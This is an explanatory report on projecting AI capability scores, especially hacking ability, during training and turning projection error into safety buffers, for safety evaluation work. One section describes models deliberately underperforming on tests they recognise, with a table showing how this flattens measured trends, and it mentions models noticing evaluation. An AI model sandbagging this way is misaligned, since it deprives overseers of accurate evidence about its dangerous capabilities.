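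The team increased one kind of data at a time to measure what each contributed. They used the negative logarithm of the success rate as a loss and fitted a power law to the part that more data could remove. For an eight-billion-parameter model on software repair, doubling the number of environments removed about 24% of this reducible loss. Doubling the number of tasks removed about 15%, and doubling the attempts at each task removed only 7%. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) trained 849 models and similarly found that, as the amount of data grew, more varied tools and databases helped more than additional tasks.

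A forecaster who knows only the planned compute could therefore be badly wrong about an agent. The plan for the environments may also change during development. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports using each version of a computer-use model to find its weak areas, then updating both the fine-tuning data and the reinforcement learning tasks before training the next. Scores from successive versions then come from different training recipes, so even a smooth rise doesn't show that one formula will continue to hold.

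It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning follows predictable laws at all. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) examined agents in Craftax, a game-like environment, rather than language models. Its fitted laws were accurate, but the best performance for a given amount of compute did not follow a single trend throughout training. The paper concludes that such laws need not exist for every environment.

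Khatri and colleagues left agents to future work, and He and colleagues did not include hacking among their tasks. Software repair is probably the closest of the tested fields to cyberattacks, since both require reading code and running commands. But an attack also requires the model to work out how an unfamiliar system works, often over many more steps, so a curve for software repair is weak evidence about cyber capability.

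### Expressing later gains as extra training compute

A developer may also want to allow for methods that no checkpoint has yet received. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for such improvements, the compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = C′/C

The gain from an improvement is C′/C, where C is the compute used to train the model and C′ is the compute that a model without the improvement would have needed to reach the same score. Toolformer, for example, had 6.7 billion parameters and had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outperformed GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. The gain on those questions was therefore more than 20.

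| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times higher |
| An agent that plans and corrects its own code | Over 10 on HumanEval | About 80 times higher |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions with a second model | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times higher |

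Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above five, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues compared published results rather than running their own experiments. Those results often gave only a lower limit on the gain, and Davidson and colleagues don't place much confidence in any single figure.

Even a fivefold gain could raise the invented pretraining run's final score from 25% to 77%. The run used 20 trillion tokens. If an improvement were worth five times as much data, the model would perform as if it had trained on 100 trillion tokens, which gives 77% under the same formulas. An improvement worth five times as much compute would probably raise the score further, because a developer with that much more compute would also train a larger model.

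The conversion works badly when a skill depends mostly on post-training. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, had a gain of over 3,900 on following instructions but none on many other language benchmarks, so no single multiplier can represent both results. If an untuned model would fail a hacking exercise with any realistic amount of compute, the gain is effectively infinite and the forecaster can't use it.

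These estimates are now mainly of historical interest. Standard post-training includes step-by-step reasoning, so a developer who multiplied the 2023 figures together and applied the result to a current model would count some gains twice. Davidson and colleagues were unsure how gains combine or whether they change as models grow. Newer post-training methods can also make a model score higher than an older one with the same pretraining loss.

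Post-training no longer always takes little compute compared with pretraining. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from early 2025, used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. In a more recent, direct comparison of the two kinds of compute, Shen and colleagues found that the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for their smallest chess model as the total budget grew. That result may not carry over to frontier models, but it suggests that an allowance based on a fixed, small amount of post-training would soon be out of date.

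### When a model underperforms in the test

A checkpoint may also score below its ability for reasons that have little to do with missing training. It may refuse, run out of space before answering, or give up on a task it could have finished. A model might even underperform deliberately if it has learned to recognise tests and avoid the consequences of a high score.

A shortfall that stays in proportion only lowers the curve, but one that changes during training bends it. Suppose a model's true success rate rises steadily, but it also holds back, for whatever reason, on a growing share of the tasks:

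| Checkpoint | True success rate | Share of tasks on which it holds back | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| Second | 20% | 20% | 16% |
| Third | 30% | 40% | 18% |
| Fourth | 40% | 60% | 16% |

The true rate has quadrupled, but the measured scores seem to plateau, so a curve fitted to them would predict little further danger. Scores can also rise faster than ability if checkpoints make fewer formatting mistakes over time, as Qin and colleagues observed in one case.

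Testers can catch many accidental failures by counting refusals, invalid commands and unfinished answers separately from wrong answers. Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect because it can look like an ordinary wrong answer. One warning sign would be that scores on hazardous tasks stop rising while scores on harmless tasks of similar difficulty keep improving.

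## What do trends across earlier models add to the projection?

Halfway through a training run, a developer may have only three or four checkpoints worth comparing, none of which has gone through full post-training. The developer can get a second estimate by fitting a trend curve to the capability scores of earlier finished models, its own or other companies', and using it to predict the next model's score. Testers scored those earlier models after post-training, so the curve includes a typical gain from it.

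Suppose four earlier models, released six months apart, scored 6%, 8%, 20% and 26% on a hacking test. The forecaster first converts each score s to

ln(s/(1 − s))

which turns an S-curve into a straight line. The line that best fits the four converted scores puts the next model at 41%. But four points can't fix the slope precisely, and individual models land above or below the line, so the 80% prediction interval runs from 26% to 58%. Even this range holds only if progress continues at the same pace.

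In the earlier example of provisional post-training, the checkpoints gave a forecast of 38% to 44%, so here the two methods would agree. If the checkpoints had pointed to 15%, the developer should look for the cause before averaging the two figures. The testers may have failed to bring out the checkpoints' full ability, or the new model may be worse at hacking, for instance because the team removed some material from the training data. Even when the two methods agree, both estimates would be too low if testers gave every model too little computation.

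A trend curve also needs a horizontal axis. Release date is the simplest choice, but it assumes that progress is steady. Training compute doesn't account for better algorithms, and companies often keep it secret. Pretraining loss reflects better algorithms but not post-training. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using the models' scores on ordinary benchmarks as the axis.

### Predicting a new test from old benchmarks

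Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, fitted trends across 77 open base models from 21 families. They call these trends observational because they used existing models rather than a series trained for the purpose. They collected each model's scores on ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They then used principal component analysis to find the few weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models.

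Three combinations, or capability factors, accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first alone for nearly 80%. The first is roughly an average of all the benchmarks. The second emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflects programming. To predict a new task, the researchers tested the models on it and fitted an S-curve:

score = h/(1 + exp(−(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + c)))

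S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's values on the three factors. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ and the constant c depend on the task, and h, which the researchers kept between 0.8 and 1, sets the highest attainable score. A forecaster can then use a stronger model's benchmark scores alone to predict how it will do on the task.

The factors allow comparisons between different families. Within a family, the first factor rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute, but some families gained more from the same compute than others. Ruan and colleagues could therefore express a model's ability at a task as the compute that a Llama 2 model would have needed to match it. Calculating this kind of effective compute doesn't require knowing how the model was trained.

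In the main test, the researchers fitted the curves to 47 models that had used no more compute than the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, then predicted the scores of 30 models that had used more. The test included four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, such as unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. The factors predicted where performance would begin to rise sharply, even when the models used for fitting did poorly, while forecasts from training compute were much less accurate. Ruan and colleagues registered their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3.1, and the forecasts for the four emergent tasks remained accurate.

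They had similar success predicting the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, a collection of agent tasks that require many rounds of action. The predictions were based on much weaker models, and programming ability had a large weight in the formula. This is encouraging for forecasting cyber capabilities, but two held-out models are too few to show how often such forecasts fail.

The method can also estimate gains from better elicitation. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to plain answers on GSM8K and another to answers after step-by-step reasoning. Using only weaker models, they correctly predicted that the gap would widen as models improved. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern with reinforcement learning.

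For a safety team, the most useful result may be that forecasts based on 12 well-chosen models were almost as accurate as those based on all 47. A new dangerous capability evaluation has no scores from earlier models, but a developer could get them by running it on a dozen older models.

The forecast would still depend on the new model having the usual mix of abilities. If the developer had filtered the training data as O'Brien and colleagues did, general benchmarks would give too high a forecast for a biology test. Extra training on security exercises would make the forecast for a hacking test too low. The benchmarks must also be hard enough, because models that score close to 100% on all of them look equally capable.

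A developer in the middle of a run also has to project the checkpoint's factors to the end of pretraining, because they describe the checkpoint and not the final model. The factors' straight-line relationship with the logarithm of compute suggests a way to do this. However, Ruan and colleagues established that relationship with finished models of different sizes, and it may not hold for undecayed checkpoints.

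### OpenAI's loss series

Loss is a more durable axis than benchmark scores. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, points out that models had largely saturated the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era by the time of GPT-4. OpenAI meanwhile went on measuring progress by perplexity on held-out text. If L is the pretraining loss,

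perplexity = e^L

so log-perplexity is simply another name for the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as about a coin toss. Pachocki gave values for several models on OpenAI's internal codebase and described what each could do. The probabilities in the table are e^(−L), the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens.

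| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model, not named | About 0.76 | 47% | Solving open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" in the last range, but says he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also says it wasn't clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which earlier values. The series therefore can't be used to forecast a score on a particular test. At most, it gives a developer who predicts a final loss of 0.70 a reason to broaden the tests before the run gets there. Pachocki also set the range by judgement, based on a few milestones he picked out afterwards,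 rather than by fitting a formula.

If progress speeds up, a trend against release date would predict scores that are too low, but a trend against loss might still hold. Pachocki thinks that AI systems could produce many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as they recently did in mathematics. The loss of OpenAI's models already fell much faster in 2026 than before, which he attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and in smaller part to automation.

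### The proposed limits and their critics

Pachocki also proposes using perplexity and other measurements to set common limits. Developers would commit not to cross these limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning. He expects current alignment checks to work less well at lower losses, and he expects models to get better at noticing that they are being tested. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* (2026) noted that he did not name a first limit or a date.

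OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, followed with a post on 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and said developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They called perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for these thresholds, and wanted the criteria for passing the first to focus on whether developers can still monitor their models. The post contains no numerical limit. According to Infocom, a Greek technology outlet, it also does not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

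Pachocki lists four difficulties with his measure:

- Developers use different test texts and training data, so their values are hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It leaves out advances after pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but does not lower its perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest loss that any model could reach on the test text.

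The unknown minimum also makes it hard to judge the size of an improvement. If the minimum is 0.50, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23% of the loss that a better model could eliminate, but if the minimum is 0.65, the same fall removes 55%. Pachocki expects small improvements near the minimum to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence, so a forecaster who assumes the same gain from each 0.01 drop in loss may underestimate the improvement.

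Microsoft has shown that comparisons between companies are possible in favourable circumstances. Zvi Mowshowitz, who discusses the proposal in his newsletter, thezvi, quotes the company's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, as reporting a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. Microsoft had access to OpenAI's test text and used the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suleyman suggested bits per byte for developers whose tokenizers differ:

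bits per byte = loss per token/(ln 2 × average bytes per token)

Converting loss to bits per byte corrects for differences in how models split text into tokens, but not for differences in training data. A loss of 0.76 per token equals 0.27 bits per byte if a token covers four bytes on average, but 0.37 if it covers three. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that OpenAI measured loss on code, which recent models have seen more of in training, so those models' scores may exaggerate general progress. Outsiders can't check this because the codebase is private.

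Another objection is that a lower loss need not mean a more accurate model. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, shows that a model can become more accurate and still have worse perplexity than less accurate models if it also becomes overconfident. Suppose every question has two possible answers. One model is right 80% of the time and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 80%, for an average loss of 0.50. Another is right 90% of the time but always gives its chosen answer a probability of 99.9%, so each mistake adds a lot to its loss, which averages 0.69. A limit on loss would treat the more accurate model as the weaker one. But pretraining directly penalises this kind of overconfidence, and the paper's experiments mostly used artificial tasks such as copying strings of bits, so the problem is probably small for an average over ordinary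 text.

Omitting post-training is much more serious. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although almost three years separated them. A forecast from loss alone would have missed nearly everything OpenAI's models gained in that time. Pachocki's essay partly answers this by saying that pretraining creates latent abilities and later work brings them out. In his account, GPT-4's skill at reasoning step by step motivated OpenAI to develop reasoning models. That may be right, but a safety team needs to know what the final model will do, and on this account models with the same loss can behave very differently.

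Mowshowitz also questions how much of the improvement at 0.76 the loss explains, because nearly everything in AI improves over time. Separating the effect of loss from that of time requires models with similar losses from different dates.

### How much do models improve at the same loss?

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), Ivanov made this comparison with open-weight models, whose base versions anyone can test. He used every reasoning model with an available base model and a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for his machine. The research organisation Epoch AI calculates the ECI from many ordinary benchmarks. The 19 models he tested came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters.

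Ivanov measured each base model's loss, adjusted it for the tokenizer, and fitted

ECI = a − b × loss + g × release date

with the date in years. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores. The estimate of g was 6.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. If two models have the same loss and one came out a year later, the newer one should therefore score about 6.9 points higher.

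Ivanov estimated that the best open-weight reasoning models gained 13.3 points a year overall. Models whose loss did not change would still gain 6.9 points a year, or 52% of that pace (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for closed models.

The 52% estimate hardly changed whether Ivanov measured loss on web pages, code or a miscellaneous collection of text, all more recent than the models' training data. This makes Ord's worry about code less pressing, although we can't tell from open models whether OpenAI's private codebase is a fair test of OpenAI's models. Restricting the analysis to one company's models changed the estimate more, but 52% stayed within the margin of error.

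Ivanov says it is "far from given" that the figure transfers to closed models. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in July 2026 that an open-weight model trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months on its cyber tests, compared with six to ten months for models from the first nine months of 2025. Although the gap is small, open models may owe their progress to a different balance of pretraining and post-training than closed models. A cap would also change that balance. If developers could no longer lower the loss, they would put more effort into post-training and longer reasoning. Gains at a fixed loss might then speed up, and the true slowdown could be smaller than Ivanov's estimate. He also notes that a developer might raise a model's loss artificially. For example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could otherwise be as capable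 as any other.

The meaning of a point on the index is also somewhat uncertain. The Effective Altruism Forum post *general capability and capabilities generally* compares the ECI to an IQ scale, on which equal intervals need not represent equal increases in ability. The 52% compares two rates on the same scale, so it is informative only if a point means about the same for the weaker models in the sample as for the strongest.

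A curve from loss to capability goes out of date. Suppose a developer expects a new model to match the final loss of one released nine months earlier. By Ivanov's estimate, the new model would score about five points higher on the ECI, so reusing the old model's result would make the forecast too low. The developer can correct for this by including the release date in the fit. The size of the correction for hacking or biology is unknown because the ECI covers ordinary benchmarks.

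### A cyber trend that kept speeding up

The clearest published trend in a dangerous capability comes from AISI, and it shows how quickly such a curve can become outdated. The institute gives models self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. From the results, it estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a given probability. The length of a task is the time that a human expert would need for it. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

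H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, and the UK government announced that figure in December, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026, the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). The same post puts Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes for an 80% chance of success. From that starting point, the two rates give these horizons:

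| Time ahead | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 27 minutes | 39 minutes |
| 12 months | 45 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| 24 months | 2.1 hours | 9.2 hours |

A developer in the middle of a run usually needs to project only a few months ahead, where the difference is still moderate. But the next two models that AISI reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded even the faster trend. AISI had tested its estimate by leaving out one model at a time, which gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Such a test can show that the curve fits past models well, but not that the next model will follow it.

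These tests can't measure exactly how far the two models exceeded the trend. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. With so few failures on the longest tasks, AISI could not estimate the task length at which the models would start to fail. It was also unsure whether the models marked a new, faster trend or a single departure from the old one.

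To keep the models comparable, AISI made the test harder by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and using simple software tools. Without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. The trend therefore measures progress under fixed conditions and understates what an attacker using more tokens could do.

*AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (The Decoder, 2026) describes an independent study of 291 tasks by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm. The firm found that models' time horizon at a 50% success rate has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. When the researchers raised GPT-5.3 Codex's token budget from two million to ten million, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, which equals about ten months of progress at the rate since 2024. A developer who tests a new checkpoint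 with a different budget from the one used for earlier models could easily mistake the budget's effect for a jump in capability, or fail to notice a real jump.

A model's place on the curve also depends on which checkpoint AISI tests. After its first report on Mythos Preview, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of the same model on its two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must attack in many steps. The newer checkpoint solved "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in three of ten. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of the frontier.

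Later results suggest that progress has remained fast, but they don't provide a new doubling time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for the attacker. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow down and called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026). But the simulated network had no human defenders. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre cautioned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected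 organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

GPT-5.6 Sol solved the Zero Energy range in none of its runs, so a forecaster counting solved runs had no trend to extend and no warning that the next models tested would solve it every time. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range. At the rate estimated in February, the time horizon would more than double in that time, so testers would have to design a range well beyond the abilities of current frontier models for it to still be too hard for new models when it is ready.

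## How is projection error turned into a safety buffer?

To act safely on a projected score, a developer needs some idea of how wrong it could be, and the safety buffer between the alert threshold and the capability threshold has to be wide enough to allow for that error. Researchers have measured most of these errors on ordinary benchmarks, so a buffer for hacking or biology still depends partly on judgement.

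The errors are easiest to combine after converting each score s to its log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), the formula that straightened the trend across earlier models. A score of 25% has log-odds of −1.10, 50% has 0 and 60% has 0.41. Near 50%, a change of 0.1 in log-odds corresponds to about 2.5 percentage points.

### Where the errors come from

Many specialised tests have few tasks, which makes their scores imprecise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for n independent tasks that a model either solves or fails:

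standard error = √(s(1 − s)/n)

With 40 hacking exercises and a score of 25%, the standard error is 6.8 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many exercises. Related tasks provide less information than independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. Hacking exercises that share a target system could lead to a similar underestimate.

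Repeated attempts at each exercise reduce only the error caused by randomness in the model's answers. In an example where exercises range evenly from impossible to trivial, Miller calculates that unlimited attempts would remove at most two-thirds of the variance, the square of the standard error. The rest comes from the choice of exercises. Some of that cancels when a developer compares two checkpoints on the same exercises, but it still matters when the developer wants to estimate the model's hacking ability in general.

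The formula is also unreliable on small tests. If a model fails all 40 exercises, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although a model with a true success rate of 7% would also fail all 40 about one time in 20. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions and recommends Bayesian intervals, among other methods. Even on larger tests, the published error bars may be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, so the true standard errors would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

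Scores also move up and down between neighbouring checkpoints. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that over the last 30 checkpoints of one-billion-parameter models, scores on ARC Challenge covered a range of 1.7 percentage points. They define a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of the last checkpoints' scores divided by their average, and measured it on the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 models, using 30 checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart:

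| Benchmark | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| ARC Challenge | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| GSM8K | 15.3% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| HumanEval | 12.4% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 3.7% |
| MATH (500 problems) | 53.9% | 16.8% | 14.6% | 8.9% |

These noise figures are percentages of the score, so 6.3% noise at a score of 25% means a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The noise was worst where the model had to write out a solution and was still weak at the task, which is usually the case when someone gives hacking exercises to an early checkpoint. More questions don't necessarily reduce the noise. A set of over 30,000 machine-written questions was noisier than 300 questions from an easier version of ARC.

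Heineman and colleagues also trained 20 one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seed or the order of their data. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more across a run's final checkpoints also varied more between these runs, so a run's recent checkpoints can indicate roughly how much chance affects a score, without training more models. Five checkpoints were enough for a rough estimate, but most benchmarks needed about 20 checkpoints to get within 20% of the true noise. Halfway through a run, the developer would first have to subtract the upward trend in the scores.

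When Heineman and colleagues predicted a 13-billion-parameter model's scores from smaller models, their errors were larger on noisier benchmarks. Noise accounted for about 43% of the variation in error between the 30 benchmarks. Averaging each small model's last few checkpoints reduced the error on 20 of them. The error fell from 7.5 to 3.9 points on GSM8K but rose from 7.7 to 8.9 on HumanEval.

The projected loss adds its own error, which the steep part of the S-curve magnifies. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several scaling laws to low-compute training runs and predicted the losses of 112 high-compute ones. Its own formula was off by 0.60% on average and the Chinchilla form by about 2.3%. In the invented run, where the log-odds change by 1 for every 0.02 of loss, those errors would shift the log-odds by 0.55 and 2.1. A forecast from the run's own cooled checkpoints should be more accurate, although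 *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) illustrates that the error band widens as the forecast extends further, even when the forecaster knows the irreducible loss.

Even with a perfect loss forecast, the curve that converts loss to score can be wrong. Moving that curve's midpoint by 0.01 changed the invented run's final score from 25% to 35%, or 0.5 in log-odds. Data from more old models may not reduce this error much. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) calculated 95% prediction intervals for ordinary benchmark scores, and nearly all of them contained the observed score. The width of these intervals came mainly from real variation between models rather than from imprecise fitting.

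The gain from post-training is harder to estimate. METR (2024) tested several agents on 195 moderately easy tasks, such as repairing a server or answering research questions. The base version of GPT-4 solved 5%, and the version that OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30% with the same simple software. Better prompts and tools, along with a second model that chose among possible actions, raised the rate to 38%. OpenAI's post-training therefore raised the log-odds of success by 2.1, and METR's additions raised them by about 0.36, although the second gain was not statistically significant. The first gain may be too high because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. The second may understate what others could achieve, because METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's restricted service.

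Finally, the forecaster may extend the wrong curve. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined four published sets of training runs, using the Chinchilla formula and the usual search from about 3,000 starting points, and found other constants that fitted the measured losses at least as well. When extended to 300 times the largest run's compute, these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in how much compute they predicted for a given loss. The difference would be far smaller halfway through a run, when the curve only has to be extended to twice the compute.

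To address this, they divide the possible values of the formula's constants into boxes, discard every box that can't contain a good fit, and report the highest and lowest forecasts from the rest. This range accounts for uncertainty in the constants, but not for the possibility that the formula has the wrong shape. Krajewski and colleagues found no single shape that extrapolated best on every benchmark.

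### Why the decision needs an upper bound

A central estimate is about as likely to be too low as too high. If a developer went ahead with every model whose central estimate was just under the capability threshold, nearly half of those models would cross it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats a capability threshold as a condition for going ahead with a risky activity, so a developer without adequate safety measures needs good evidence that the model will stay below it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) identifies underestimates as the errors that endanger safety, because they give developers a false sense of security.

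An upper prediction bound is a score that the final result should exceed only rarely, say 5% of the time. The invented run's projected score is 25%, or −1.10 in log-odds. If the checkpoints have already had a short course of fine-tuning and full post-training will add 0.80 in log-odds, the central estimate is −1.10 + 0.80 = −0.30, which converts back to 42.6%.

Suppose the developer estimates three independent errors, each given as a standard deviation:

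| Source | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Projected loss, uncertain by 0.005 | 0.25 |
| Curve from loss to score | 0.40 |
| Noise in the final test result | 0.20 |

The last figure would suit a test of 130 tasks with another two points of noise between checkpoints. Independent errors partly cancel, so they combine as squares:

√(0.25² + 0.40² + 0.20²) = 0.51

If the errors follow a normal distribution, 95% of results fall below a point 1.645 standard deviations above the centre:

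−0.30 + 1.645 × 0.51 = 0.54

The upper bound is a score of about 63%. If the capability threshold is 60%, a developer relying on the central estimate could carry on, but one using the upper bound would need stronger safeguards or a fuller assessment. Under these assumptions, the chance that the final score exceeds 60% is between 8% and 9%.

Removing all the noise from the final test would lower the bound only to 62%, while halving the error in the curve from loss to score would lower it to 58%, which is below the threshold. If the error in the curve comes from having too little data, running the test on more of the earlier models would be a better use of effort than writing more tasks.

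But the bound of 63% is too low, because it was calculated as if the post-training gain were exactly 0.8 and the chosen curves were correct. If the gain has a standard deviation of 0.4, the bound rises to 68%. The three original errors may also not be independent. A late change in the training data could make both the loss forecast and the curve from loss to score wrong, and if all three errors moved together, the bound would be 75% even if the gain were known exactly. The risk of choosing the wrong formula has no standard deviation, so the developer can instead calculate the bound with each formula that fits the data reasonably well and use the highest result, though the right formula may not be among them.

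### How large the buffer has to be

The same reasoning can be turned round to find the alert threshold. A model that scores just below the alert threshold today may improve before anyone tests it again. The developer may have underestimated that improvement. The test may have missed some of the model's ability, and other people may later find better ways to use the model. The buffer has to be large enough that all of this together would not take the model past the capability threshold:

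buffer = growth until the next test + projection error + under-elicitation + later gains

METR similarly argues for a safety margin because improvements could come from the developer before the next round of testing or from malicious or reckless outsiders, especially if somebody steals the weights. The terms add directly because growth, under-elicitation and later gains all push in the same direction. Only the random errors within the projection-error term partly cancel.

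Halfway through the invented run, the model has scored about 7%, and the capability threshold is 60%. In applying the rule, the developer can either wait until after post-training to test again, or test a cooled copy at 15 trillion tokens and keep the weights secure and the model unreleased until then.

| Term, in log-odds | Next test after post-training | Next test at 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
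| Growth until the next test | 2.21 | 0.86 |
| Projection error | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Under-elicitation | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Later gains | 0.40 | 0 |
| Buffer | 3.75 | 2.00 |
| Alert threshold | 3% | 17% |

The growth of 2.21 is 1.41 from the rest of pretraining plus 0.80 from post-training. The projection error is 1.645 × 0.51, kept the same in both columns for simplicity. The 0.40 for later gains is close to the gain METR achieved with better tools.

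With the longer gap, the alert threshold is 3%, so the halfway score of 7% already sets off the alert. A 3% threshold is also hardly usable, because it means three successes on a test of 100 tasks. With the shorter gap, the model passes for now. At 15 trillion tokens, however, it would score about 16%, above the alert threshold of about 8% for the rest of the run, including release. The extra test postpones the alert, but a quarter of pretraining would still be left when it came. Good security matters because someone who stole the model could do the post-training without waiting for the developer's next test.

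Under-elicitation is probably the hardest term to estimate. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, treat the test result as the highest level of danger that testers manage to detect, which can be too low but never too high. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance that testers have noticed a crossing once the model is a distance d beyond the threshold is

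chance = 1 − e^(−r × d)

where r is the sensitivity. With r = 4 per unit of log-odds, the model is on average 0.25 past the threshold before anyone notices, so the allowance of 0.30 in the table may look sufficient. But it would cover only 70% of cases, and covering 95% would take 0.75. The model is purely theoretical, and Bova and colleagues say that measuring sensitivity accurately will usually be difficult. It does suggest that a gap in the tests just above the threshold is dangerous, because a model could then keep improving without any test registering it.

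### Score, compute or time?

A developer can state a buffer in points on a test, as a multiple of training compute, or as a period of time. A buffer in points is easy to check, but the same number of points can cover very different amounts of training. In the invented run, going from 50% to 60% takes a third more training data, while going from 85% to 95% takes nearly five times as much. A ten-point buffer therefore covers the least training in the middle of the S-curve, where scores rise fastest.

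A buffer measured in points can also be misleading near the top of a test. If 8% of the tasks have errors that make them unsolvable, no model can score above 92%, so none could reach a capability threshold of 95%. Converting to log-odds does not help unless the developer knows the real ceiling. A test near its ceiling also distinguishes less well between models. Heineman and colleagues compared the noise between checkpoints with the spread of scores among models trained with similar compute. On SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations, the spread was 8.7 times the noise at the scale of the smallest OLMo 2 model but only about twice the noise at the scale of the largest. A developer whose test is near its ceiling needs a harder test rather than a wider buffer.

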